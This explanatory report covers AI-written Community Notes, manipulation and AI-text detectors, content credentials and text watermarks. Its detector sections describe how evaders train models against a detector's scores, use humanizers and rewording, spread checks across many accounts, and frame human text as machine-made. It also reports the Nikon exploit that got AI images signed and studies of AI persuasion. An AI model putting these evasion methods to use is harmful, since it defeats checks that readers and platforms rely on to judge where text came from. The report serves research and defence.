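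The AI notes then did worse on the same posts because they often came later. The AI writer had to wait until enough people had flagged a post, and among posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Human notes got a median of 51 ratings and AI notes got 22, and the scoring method pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54 percent of the remaining cases. Left-leaning and centrist raters scored AI notes roughly ten points out of 100 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

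Purnell's figures for notes with a verdict need caution because they leave out the roughly 80 percent of AI notes that X neither displayed nor rejected. Some of these had too few ratings, while others had plenty of support, but only from one side. Notes often fail for that second reason, and the figures don't count those failures.

In both studies, raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and less often called them biased, but they also more often thought the AI notes were unnecessary. Li and Bakker's AI note writer sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

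### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes, and the system may publish a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies all 19,146 versions published by early May 2026.

Human suggestions improved the notes. The last versions scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Partisans could also use this process to influence wording without writing a note themselves. The evidence so far is somewhat reassuring, since the system adopted about 38 percent of suggestions that criticized a source but only about 1 percent of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment, though notes improved less when it adopted suggestions from people with extreme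 viewpoints.

But only 1.8 percent of Collaborative Notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people alone. A shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the problem. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, and only about 41 percent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues still think these notes are worth improving, because 76.5 percent of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other proposed note.

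### What faster coverage is worth

The strongest argument for AI writers is that they can reach more posts sooner. In June 2026 the Community Writer proposed the first lasting note on 60 percent of the posts that it and another writer both covered. A typical post reached the largest list about three hours after it went up, and Purnell found that AI notes took a median of six hours to get a verdict. Together these delays come to about nine hours. As a rough comparison, using the assumptions of the earlier example, a note that appeared after nine hours would prevent about 23 percent of the post's reposts, while one that appeared after 18 hours would prevent 8 percent.

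AI writers also cover posts that people don't. Miller and colleagues report that 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal, and take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. Some probably were, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing because an AI usually proposes a note first. Another 30 percent had no AI proposal, so human writers still cover many posts that AI misses.

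AI note writers may help least with the most divisive claims. Quotas reward writers whose notes get displayed, and the Community Writer skips posts that its software predicts are unlikely to get a successful note. It skipped 83 percent of the posts in the largest list. Many of these were probably harmless or too obscure to attract ratings, but the quotas also give writers a reason to avoid posts where the two camps disagree about the facts. This would widen the gap that Community Notes already has on divisive claims.

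### A few operators

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. The online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* recorded a peak AI share of 58.84 percent on May 5, counting Collaborative Notes. Keith Coleman, who runs product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of displayed AI notes shows that people value them.

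X's quotas don't prevent one operator from becoming this large, because an operator can run several accounts. In June the Community Writer submitted about 1,430 notes a day, nearly three times the limit for one writer. The company behind X therefore wrote about half of the notes on its own platform, although the system's designers initially worried that people didn't want a technology company deciding what was misleading.

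Contributors can still reject any of these notes, which is an important check, but they judge one note at a time. The operator of an AI note writer could give readers a one-sided picture by concentrating accurate notes on one party's mistakes. A campaign's volunteers could do the same, but rival volunteers would find it much harder to match a machine that submits 1,430 notes a day. Outsiders can look for such a pattern in X's published data, if they can agree on how many mistakes each party made.

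The design of an AI note writer also affects which sources people see. Li and Bakker told theirs to look for sources from across the political spectrum. It cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent for human notes, and cited posts on X much less often than people did. Another operator could leave out that instruction, which would affect every note its AI wrote.

### Too few raters

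X can add AI writers much faster than it can find human raters. But Purnell calculated that contributors cast only 304 ratings for each displayed AI note, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. The Community Writer saves raters further work by deleting notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

But using fewer ratings makes manipulation easier. De and colleagues found that AI notes had a median of 12 raters, compared with 23 for human notes. Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings were generally easier to push over the threshold, because there are fewer honest ratings to offset each fake one. Early deletion could cause a similar problem if hostile raters get to a good note first. The deletion software takes into account which side the ratings come from, which should help, but nobody has published a test of how well it resists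 manipulation.

Manipulated ratings could also affect more than one note, because an AI writer's quota depends on how people rate its notes. Accounts that faked support for one writer would raise the number of notes it can publish.

### Learning what both camps will accept

Community Notes has produced an unusual public record of which short messages people with opposing views both find helpful. X already uses such data to train one of the models behind the Community Writer, an AI note writer. Miller and colleagues credit this training with improving the model's research, judgment and presentation.

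A campaign might use the same record to train a model to write text that appeals to both camps, for advertisements or private messages that no contributor will rate. This is an inference that none of these studies tested, but there are reasons to think it could work. Selvam and colleagues' small model could predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text alone with moderate accuracy, so there are patterns for a larger model to learn. Successful AI writers also get their ratings in real time, grouped by whether the raters are on the left, in the middle or on the right, so an operator could try different wordings and see how each group responds.

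There are also reasons to doubt this idea. A "helpful" rating doesn't show that the note changed the reader's mind, and much of what raters reward is good sourcing, which is harder to provide for a false claim. X forbids developers to use its content to train large general-purpose models, though a campaign willing to cheat might ignore the ban, and X's own company can train on the data anyway. To test the idea, researchers could train one model with the ratings and another without them, have both write true and false messages, and measure how much each message changed people's beliefs in both parties.

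## Manipulation detectors and how they can be turned around

A manipulation detector returns a score in seconds, which helps a reader who wants a warning before she finishes an article, but also a propagandist who wants to know which of ten drafts will evade detection. A campaign that wanted to learn from Community Notes would instead depend on ratings from thousands of volunteers.

### Four kinds of detector

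AI-text and deepfake detectors estimate whether AI produced a piece of text, an image, a recording or a video. Some text detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, are models trained on millions of human and AI-written texts. Others need no such training and use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, because AI systems tend to choose likely words. Deepfake detectors look for traces such as a smeared edge around a face or lips that don't match the sound. The software usually produces a score and compares it with a threshold to assign a label. The label describes only where the content came from, so a true statement by an AI gets the same label as a false one.

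Rhetoric highlighting flags faulty reasoning in an article or a draft. In Forethought's design, the software splits the text into explicit and implied claims, fetches the passages it cites, and runs classifiers trained to spot faults such as insinuation, buried assumptions or misused statistics. It then estimates how serious each fault is and chooses which ones to show. The reader sees underlining, with a one-line explanation that leads to the evidence. The earlier estimate of three million tokens per hour of reading assumes thirty pages of twenty sentences each, with five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence. Forethought thinks the tool would probably need fewer, and it published no accuracy figures with the design. It also suggests a smaller product, a button that checks an article's claim about a paper against the paper itself and shows the two side by side.

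Manipulation detectors can examine either a chatbot transcript or the chatbot itself. A transcript detector flags tactics such as flattery, false urgency and guilt-tripping. To test the chatbot, Forethought proposes "flip tests", which present the same scenario twice, changing only which company or ideology holds a position. If the verdict changes with the name, the chatbot is biased. Another version changes the user's apparent opinion to find out whether the chatbot agrees with whoever is asking. Journalists could publish the resulting scores as a ranking. Flip tests avoid much of the argument over what counts as manipulation, because they compare a chatbot's answers with each other.

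Detectors of coordinated accounts mostly look at behavior, such as when accounts post, which links they share and whom they repost, rather than at what the posts mean. The software measures how alike each pair of accounts is and picks out groups whose members resemble one another more than strangers normally would. X runs this kind of check to find Community Notes raters with suspiciously similar ratings. Somebody still has to decide what each group is, because a union that gives its members a text to post may look a lot like a bot network. The software can also miss the invented accounts behind a synthetic consensus, which are designed to behave differently from one another.

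### How accurate text detectors are

Companies that sell text detectors claim to wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of human texts. The evidence roughly supports this in simple cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both detectors labeled very few of them "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as AI made Pangram's error rate much higher and GPTZero's only a little higher, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold if less confident verdicts counted as well. Nobody could measure how much AI writing the detectors missed in later essays, since nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

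Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, found similarly good results in the laboratory. They had a language model rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram caught 96 percent of the rewrites while flagging almost none of the human originals. Results were worse when a text was partly human, came from a new model, or had been reworded to escape detection.

| Text | Share Pangram flagged | Source |
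|---|---|---|
| Abstracts rewritten by AI with an ordinary prompt | 96% | Ren and colleagues |
| Abstracts by GPT 5.4, soon after its release | 34% | Ren and colleagues |
| AI abstracts reworded to escape detection | 27% | Ren and colleagues |
| Human abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with light AI edits | 64% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) |
| Human texts with extremely minor AI edits | 43% | *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) |

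The comparison is rough because the tests used different texts and versions of Pangram. But it suggests that a researcher who asks a chatbot to fix her grammar is more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole abstract and then disguises the result. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also concludes that honest editing now carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Flags on lightly edited texts are technically correct, because an AI did change some of the words, but a university or an editor makes a mistake by treating "some AI" as "written by AI".

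The GPT 5.4 result shows how quickly an accuracy figure can go out of date. Around the time of that result, Pangram's developers reported catching 99.5 percent of the model's writing. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much, though text length or their choice of prompt may explain part of it. In May 2026, about two months after GPT 5.4 came out, a new version of Pangram did much better on their abstracts.

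Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on human sentences from 2010 and later years. It wrongly flagged 14 percent of the sentences from 2010 and 27 percent of those from 2020, although almost none of these could have come from a language model. Developers now face this problem because they can be confident that text is human only if it dates from before 2022 or if they pay people to write it under supervision.

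The choice of detector matters even more for some writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 by non-native English speakers. On the same documents, some detectors had a false positive rate below 1 percent and others had a rate of nearly 100 percent. Detectors that rely on how predictable each word is did worst, perhaps because people writing in a second language often choose common words.

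### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are manipulative, and a detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 95 manipulative posts and 495 honest ones, so about 16 percent of its flags are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 99 times as many honest posts as manipulative ones.

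Cutting the false positive rate helps a lot. At 1 percent, the same detector raises 194 flags, and about half are correct. At 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of the flags are correct. Using the detector where manipulation is more common also helps. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts were manipulative, two-thirds of the flags would be correct even at a false positive rate of 5 percent. So a detector that would be a nuisance on a whole platform could be useful for posts that users have already reported.

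False flags also add up for each person. If errors were random, someone who wrote twenty honest posts would have a 64 percent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, errors probably cluster, so some people would rarely be flagged while others, such as non-native speakers, would be flagged repeatedly.

The false positive rate depends partly on the threshold. In tests that *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces, the open-source detector Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 47 percent of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7 percent at 0.95. A higher threshold also lets more machine text through. A flag therefore means little unless its reader knows the error rate at the threshold used and how common the problem is among the texts examined.

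### Flags as accusations

Someone who is falsely flagged often struggles to disprove it. If a tool wrongly corrects a date, the writer can cite the right one. But a writer who wrote every word herself usually has only her drafts as evidence, if she kept them, while her accuser can point to a number that looks scientific.

A campaign can use a detector's false positives against a rival. If it ran a detector with a 5 percent false positive rate on 1,000 honest messages from its opponent, it would get about 50 flags, and it could publish those and leave out the other 950 results. It could also try several detectors and report the one that flagged the most, or lower the threshold to get more flags. Every published result would still be a real output of the product. This resembles tilted sampling in reliability ratings and has much the same remedy. The campaign would announce the detector, the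 threshold and the set of messages beforehand, and run its own messages through the detector as well.

People can also trick a detector into flagging human writing as AI-written. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied a detector that stores everything a language model has written and searches the store for close matches. If a teacher had the model paraphrase a student's essay, a near copy would go into the store, and the detector would then identify the student's own essay as AI-written. This worked every time in their tests. They also showed that adding a short passage to a longer human text could make the whole text look machine-made if the passage itself did, so one contributor to a shared document could discredit the others.

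If a detector raises many wrong flags, readers will probably stop paying attention to the flags. Manipulators then lose less when the detector is right, so it deters them less. Readers could also react the opposite way, seeing so many flags that they doubt honest posts. That doubt would help a politician who wanted to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

### Using a detector for practice

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Anyone who can get scores from a manipulation detector, including the people it was meant to catch, can use them as the reward and train a model to write text that the detector accepts.

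*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration that a detector can be used to train a model to evade it. The researchers measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. After less than a day of training, a small language model lowered the AUROC of a detector published by OpenAI from 0.84 to 0.63, with little loss of fluency. When the researchers accepted more loss of fluency, the AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning the detector usually scored the human text as more machine-like than the machine text.

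Models sometimes also evaded detectors they had not been trained against. The commercial detector Originality.ai's score fell from 0.99 to 0.69 against a model trained only to evade OpenAI's detector. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Sapling, did no worse than before, though both had been mediocre. Pushing evasion too far could also ruin the text, as the model that evaded GPTZero best wrote nonsense.

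That experiment used a 2023 model and detectors that are now obsolete, but detectors have continued to become less effective against people who optimize against them. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), average detection fell by 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of text. The model whose text was harder for detectors to identify was easier for human readers to identify, which suggests that people and software pick up on different features. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, commercial "humanizers", which reword AI text to make it look human, left fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites detectable. *ARB* (2026) cites a test by Mady and colleagues in which even innocent changes to ChatGPT's answers (translating, summarizing or paraphrasing them) lowered detector performance by 12 to 13 points.

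Results depend on how good the rewriting is. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), heavy rewriting by a small model lowered the share of machine texts one detector caught from 99.5 to 67.5 percent, while light rewriting made texts easier to detect because the rewriting model left its own traces. After heavy rewriting, many machine texts scored near the detection threshold but outside the range of human texts. The detectors could still rank machine texts above human ones fairly well, so a lower threshold would catch some of the missed texts but also cause more false accusations.

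Ren and colleagues simulated the contest over three rounds. In each round, a detector was trained on all the AI text from the rounds so far, and an evader then found a new way of rewording text to get past it. The evader needed more attempts as the rounds went on but kept succeeding. In the last round, the ordinary detector caught 49 percent of the AI text. The researchers attribute this to the evader moving second, which lets it keep revising its text until a fixed, published detector no longer flags it.

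Their remedy is to let the detector move last, by adapting to the batch of texts it has just received. Texts from the same model or humanizer tend to resemble one another, even if each looks human on its own. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission, and found the words "sincerely apologize" in a suspicious number of the replies. One such apology proves nothing, but fifty in a class of two hundred would be hard to explain without AI. In the last round, the adaptive detector caught 99 percent of the AI text. It hasn't been tested against real evaders on a live service, and it might also flag a campaign in which many citizens send the same letter.

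The harm from reversal depends on what the detector measures. An evader passes an AI-text detector by making the text look human, which doesn't make it any more honest. He can probably pass a check for emotionally loaded words by using calmer words to give the same false impression. But the easiest way to pass a tool that compares quotations with their sources is to quote accurately. Training a chatbot to pass flip tests would also make it less biased if the tests were varied enough, which is partly why Forethought wants such tests. Forethought also suggests changing the methods from time to time so that developers can't train for a particular test. A detector is therefore safer to share when honesty is the easiest way to pass it, and citation checks come much closer to this than judgments about tone or authorship.

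### The theoretical limit

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can tell human text from machine text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. If a phrase appears in 60 percent of machine posts and 40 percent of human posts, and the posts are otherwise alike, TV is 0.2.

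Any rule for flagging texts picks out a set of them. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and a university tolerates false accusations in 1 percent of cases, the best possible detector catches 21 percent of AI essays. Taking all possible false positive rates together gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

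If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is closer to random guessing (0.5) than to perfect detection (1). An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as language models get better at imitating people, because they found that larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came closer to human text than smaller ones. To estimate this, they had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of words, which ignores most of what makes writing distinctive.

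Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is less severe than it looks because it applies to one text at a time. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. In the example above, a detector that checked one post for the phrase would be right 60 percent of the time. Going with the majority result from 25 posts would raise that to about 85 percent, and from 101 posts to about 98 percent. The number of posts needed grows with the inverse square of TV, so if a better model halved TV to 0.1, the detector would need about 400 posts to reach 98 percent.

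Judging many posts together helps a text detector assess an account, if the posts are independent of one another and come from one source. It helps less with a single essay or email. An operator could also evade it by posting only once from each of 400 accounts, or by having a person write some of the posts. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining an author's short posts together before judging them, but that works only if the platform knows they have the same author. A detector of coordinated accounts can help by finding the accounts whose posts the text detector should judge together.

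Later results suggest that detectors struggle mainly to keep up with changes in AI text, although both sides of this debate expected the main difficulty to be machines writing like people. Ren and colleagues found that a suitably trained detector could separate human and AI abstracts almost perfectly, even from single sentences, which means that the total variation distance (TV) between those texts was still close to 1. Their detectors failed because the text had changed since training. If that is generally true, evasion today depends mainly on changing the text faster than detectors are updated, and the theoretical limit will matter only if models come much closer to human writing. Some may already be close, at least for one author. Ren and colleagues cite work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a specific writer's style, after which Pangram caught 3 percent of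 the output. It is unclear whether a detector trained on that output would do better. Watermarks, which developers add to AI output so that they can recognize it later, avoid the limit by deliberately making machine text different from human text.

### Persuasion that a detector may not see

While detectors struggled, the systems they are supposed to guard against became very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

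The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Of people who started out opposed to the policy, 48 percent ended up in favor after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

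The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did.

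This makes manipulation hard to catch for a transcript detector that looks for emotional tricks, because the listener is moved by the number of sentences, each of which may be calm and relevant. People also didn't notice the errors. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from wrong claims as from right ones. That is a reason to check facts for them, but checking takes far more computation than writing. Six AI replies of 294 words each come to about 90 sentences. On Forethought's generous assumptions, a rhetoric checker would use about 450,000 tokens on them, nearly 200 times what it took to write them. Even if a checker needed only a tenth of that, the attacker would have a large advantage in each private conversation, where the check serves only one reader.

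The AI also influenced behavior. In the last experiment, people talked with an AI or with a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had nearly vanished. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A conversation in the week before an election could still matter, and the effect may not have time to fade in people who talk to chatbots every day. But the participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle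 to get that much attention from voters who have not agreed to give it.

A tool this persuasive is symmetric in Scott Alexander's sense, meaning it works as well for false claims as for true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which they led people to adopt them. A health agency could use such a tool against a vaccine rumor as easily as someone else could use it to spread one. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that when both sides have the same system, power may shift to the companies that supply it, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

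### Whether warnings help

A detector protects a reader only if its warning changes what she believes. The simplest warning is a label identifying the message as AI-written. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive, and they see only weak evidence so far that people will discount AI arguments. Their own experiments didn't test labels.

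The labels plausibly fail because they give readers no reason to reject any particular claim, and because many people may think of an AI as well informed. Warnings with an explanation of what is wrong have done better, as Twitter's surveys on Community Notes showed. But a note corrects one claim in one post, and nobody has shown that this approach works on 37 claims in 15 minutes.

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the debate experiment and giving people no warning, an AI label, or a mark beside each claim that a checker found to be wrong. Half of the conversations should contain only accurate claims. A good warning would make false claims less persuasive without weakening true ones. A warning that weakened both equally would only make people more suspicious, which would help a campaign with weaker arguments.

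Because manipulative posts are rare, 495 of the 590 flags in the example are on honest posts. If every flag reduced readers' belief by the same amount, warnings would reduce belief in about five times as many honest posts as manipulative ones, and more effective warnings would reduce it further. Platforms need to make warnings more accurate before they make them more prominent.

### Secret, rate-limited and open detectors

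A detector's owner may want to keep it secret so that evaders can't see its scores and practice on them. But Originality.ai's fall in the experiment by Nicks and colleagues shows that evaders can practice on a similar public detector instead. If a platform removes posts its secret detector flags, evaders can also learn from the removals, though more slowly. Secrecy most hurts the people the detector wrongly accuses, because neither they nor independent researchers can find out how often it makes mistakes, or about whom. The owner benefits most, since a campaign with a good secret detector can examine a rival's messages and test its own without ever explaining a flag to anyone.

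Rate limits, which cap how many texts a person can check, would slow down someone who wants to train a model against a detector. Nicks and colleagues used at least 10,000 pairs of texts for each commercial detector, which means up to 20,000 scores. At 100 checks a day, collecting 20,000 scores would take one account 200 days, but fifty accounts only four. Someone writing a single misleading email needs very few checks. Sadasivan and colleagues found that rewording text once lowered an OpenAI detector's detection rate from 100 percent to about 92, and that using the detector's scores to choose the best of ten rewordings lowered it to 80. A limit that lets an honest author check her drafts would also allow those ten checks. Rate limits would therefore mainly stop amateurs from mass production, while organized groups would pay a little more for extra accounts.

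Evaders can learn the most from open detectors, but openness also lets outsiders test a detector on the people it may treat unfairly. The failures with non-native writing and light editing came to light because researchers could run the detectors on texts whose origin they knew. Authors can also check their own work before someone else does, and small newsrooms get the same tools as large ones. When the easiest way to pass a tool is to be accurate, as with citation checkers, openness does the defender little harm. It does much more harm with AI-text detectors, because people who use them to rewrite gain an advantage without giving their readers anything better.

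Adaptive detectors can be harder to evade, because someone who studies yesterday's version may fail against today's. But they need a steady supply of other people's text, and a few large platforms and detector companies have far more of it than anyone else. An adaptive detector therefore works best when a central authority runs it, which conflicts with Buterin's aim of building defenses that don't give such authorities more power. A person who runs a detector on her own computer can keep her reading private, but it can learn only from her own messages, which are rarely enough to show that fifty strangers received the same one.

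A detector's owner can also give people different levels of access. Independent auditors could have unlimited use of the detector, along with human texts whose origin they can verify, and publish its error rates for different groups of writers. Someone it flags could see the score, the threshold and the passages that led to the flag, and have a person review the decision. Everyone else would see only a coarse label, so an evader would learn less from each attempt than from an exact score. The evader could still learn more by submitting drafts and appealing each flag, so the owner would have to limit appeals, which would make it harder for honest people to clear themselves.

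## What provenance checking proves and whom it exposes

Detectors examine a text or picture to estimate where it came from, while provenance tools rely on records. Content credentials attach a signed record to a file. Watermarks are hidden signals an AI system puts in its output, and claim tracing follows a statement back to its evidence.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for content credentials, which Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other companies support. Under this standard, a camera or editing program digitally signs files with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one.

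Suppose a news photographer is covering a flood. She first requests a digital certificate, which links her camera's public key to an approved device or organization, and loads it onto the camera. Nikon began letting owners of its Z6 III do this in August 2025. When she takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It then writes and signs a manifest containing the hash and a set of statements called assertions. Nikon's manual says these can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer.

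An editor at the newspaper crops the picture. Her software adds a second manifest, which records the cropping and lists the original photo as an "ingredient". C2PA (2025) explains that an ingredient can also be a clip within a longer video or the prompt for an AI image generator. Readers of the finished picture can look up what each program recorded.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks that a validator, the reader's checking software, makes. It looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers, and compares the hash in the manifest with the picture's own hash. If somebody painted out a rescue boat after the editor signed, the hashes wouldn't match.

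If the picture passes the check, the reader knows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered the protected parts of the file since, but not that the scene is what it seems to be. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), which proposes a similar system for authenticating photos, accepts that a staged scene passes verification if someone shoots it with a registered, unmodified camera. A caption can also misdescribe a genuine picture, and according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), readers still need independent evidence about the caption and the event. The recorded date can expose the common trick of presenting an old flood as yesterday's, but only if readers see the date.

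### Why a public checker doesn't help the forger

Publishing a signature validator helps readers far more than forgers. A signature that is nearly right fails in the same way as a random one, so a forger who submits ten made-up signatures learns only that all ten are invalid. Even years of studying the validator's code would bring the forger no closer to the private key. Publishing an AI-text detector does the reverse, because someone can submit ten drafts and learn which one looks most human.

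The best argument that content credentials favor protection is that an honest newspaper can easily sign a picture, while a forger who wants to pass off a fake as the newspaper's must steal its key. But the key protects only against forged signatures, and an attacker may be able to get a genuine signature on a fake.

### The Nikon case

Nikon added content credentials to the Z6 III on August 27, 2025, and had confirmed a flaw by September 4. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would combine a picture from another camera with a new exposure and sign the result. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains, he only had to copy a file to the memory card and add a black image, so he didn't have to break the cryptography.

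Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen. Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Despite the suspension, cameras that already had certificates could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's service.

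Revoking a certificate helps only if validators check for revocation, and the common ones didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed validation, as they should. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation of his camera's certificate to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on the pug picture as valid. A second validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

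C2PA recommends that the signing software store proof that the certificate was in good standing at the time of signing. That wouldn't have caught the pug picture, because the certificate was still good when the camera signed. C2PA leaves later checks optional to protect privacy, since querying the issuer about one certificate reveals which certificate someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues want to make the checks compulsory, and say that validators could protect privacy better by downloading the whole list of revoked certificates.

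Golaszewski and colleagues also found weaknesses that don't require tricking a camera. An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a file because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro signs its photos but left the location outside the part of the file that the hash protects, so the researchers could insert a false location, which a validator displayed. Signatures can also expire. A picture from a pilot program by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expiration is a problem for election records, which American law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

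C2PA created a program in 2025 to certify products, but Golaszewski and colleagues say the program depends largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine source code. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Most of these faults seem fixable, because they concern what validators check and which parts of a file the signature covers. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of the team's suggested changes, but the April version addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

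The Nikon flaw is harder to rule out for good, because the key sits inside a device that the attacker owns and can experiment with. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, think an ordinary offline camera can't support high confidence and that makers need to put the key in specially protected hardware. Newer versions of the standard let a certificate record how secure the signing device is, but this would help only if validators displayed it in a way readers understood.

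### Stripped credentials

An attacker who doesn't need a signature can remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip content credentials. Honest users lose them too, because a platform that resizes a photo changes the file and usually drops its credentials.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in a database and hide an identifying number in the image as a watermark. A validator can read the number and retrieve the manifest. If there is no watermark, it can search by fingerprint, a code that stays similar when the image changes slightly, but C2PA recommends that a person review these matches because they are only approximate.

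Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results a validator could get from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of those the hash matched the file. If a platform has resized a photo, the watermark may lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools avoid showing such results, or at least mark them clearly as less certain. So recovery can help an investigator find where a photo came from, but in the most common case of stripping it can't fully restore the proof for ordinary readers.

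### How a watermark works

A watermark can also show by itself that an AI system produced something. An image watermark changes the picture slightly, in a way that people don't notice but a decoder can read. A text watermark changes how often the generator chooses certain words.

In a simple version, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a favored half and an unfavored half, then makes the favored words somewhat more likely. If "big" and "large" would fit equally well and only "large" is favored, the generator might choose "large" two times in three. The lists change after each word, so a reader doesn't see the same words repeated. The bias has almost no effect when only one word makes sense, as after "Buenos", so text with few choices of wording carries a weaker signal.

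The detector needs the key but not the language model. It rebuilds the list for each position and counts how many words were favored. Let T be the number of words, G the number that were favored and γ the share of the vocabulary on each favored list. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

This is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds what unmarked text would give on average.

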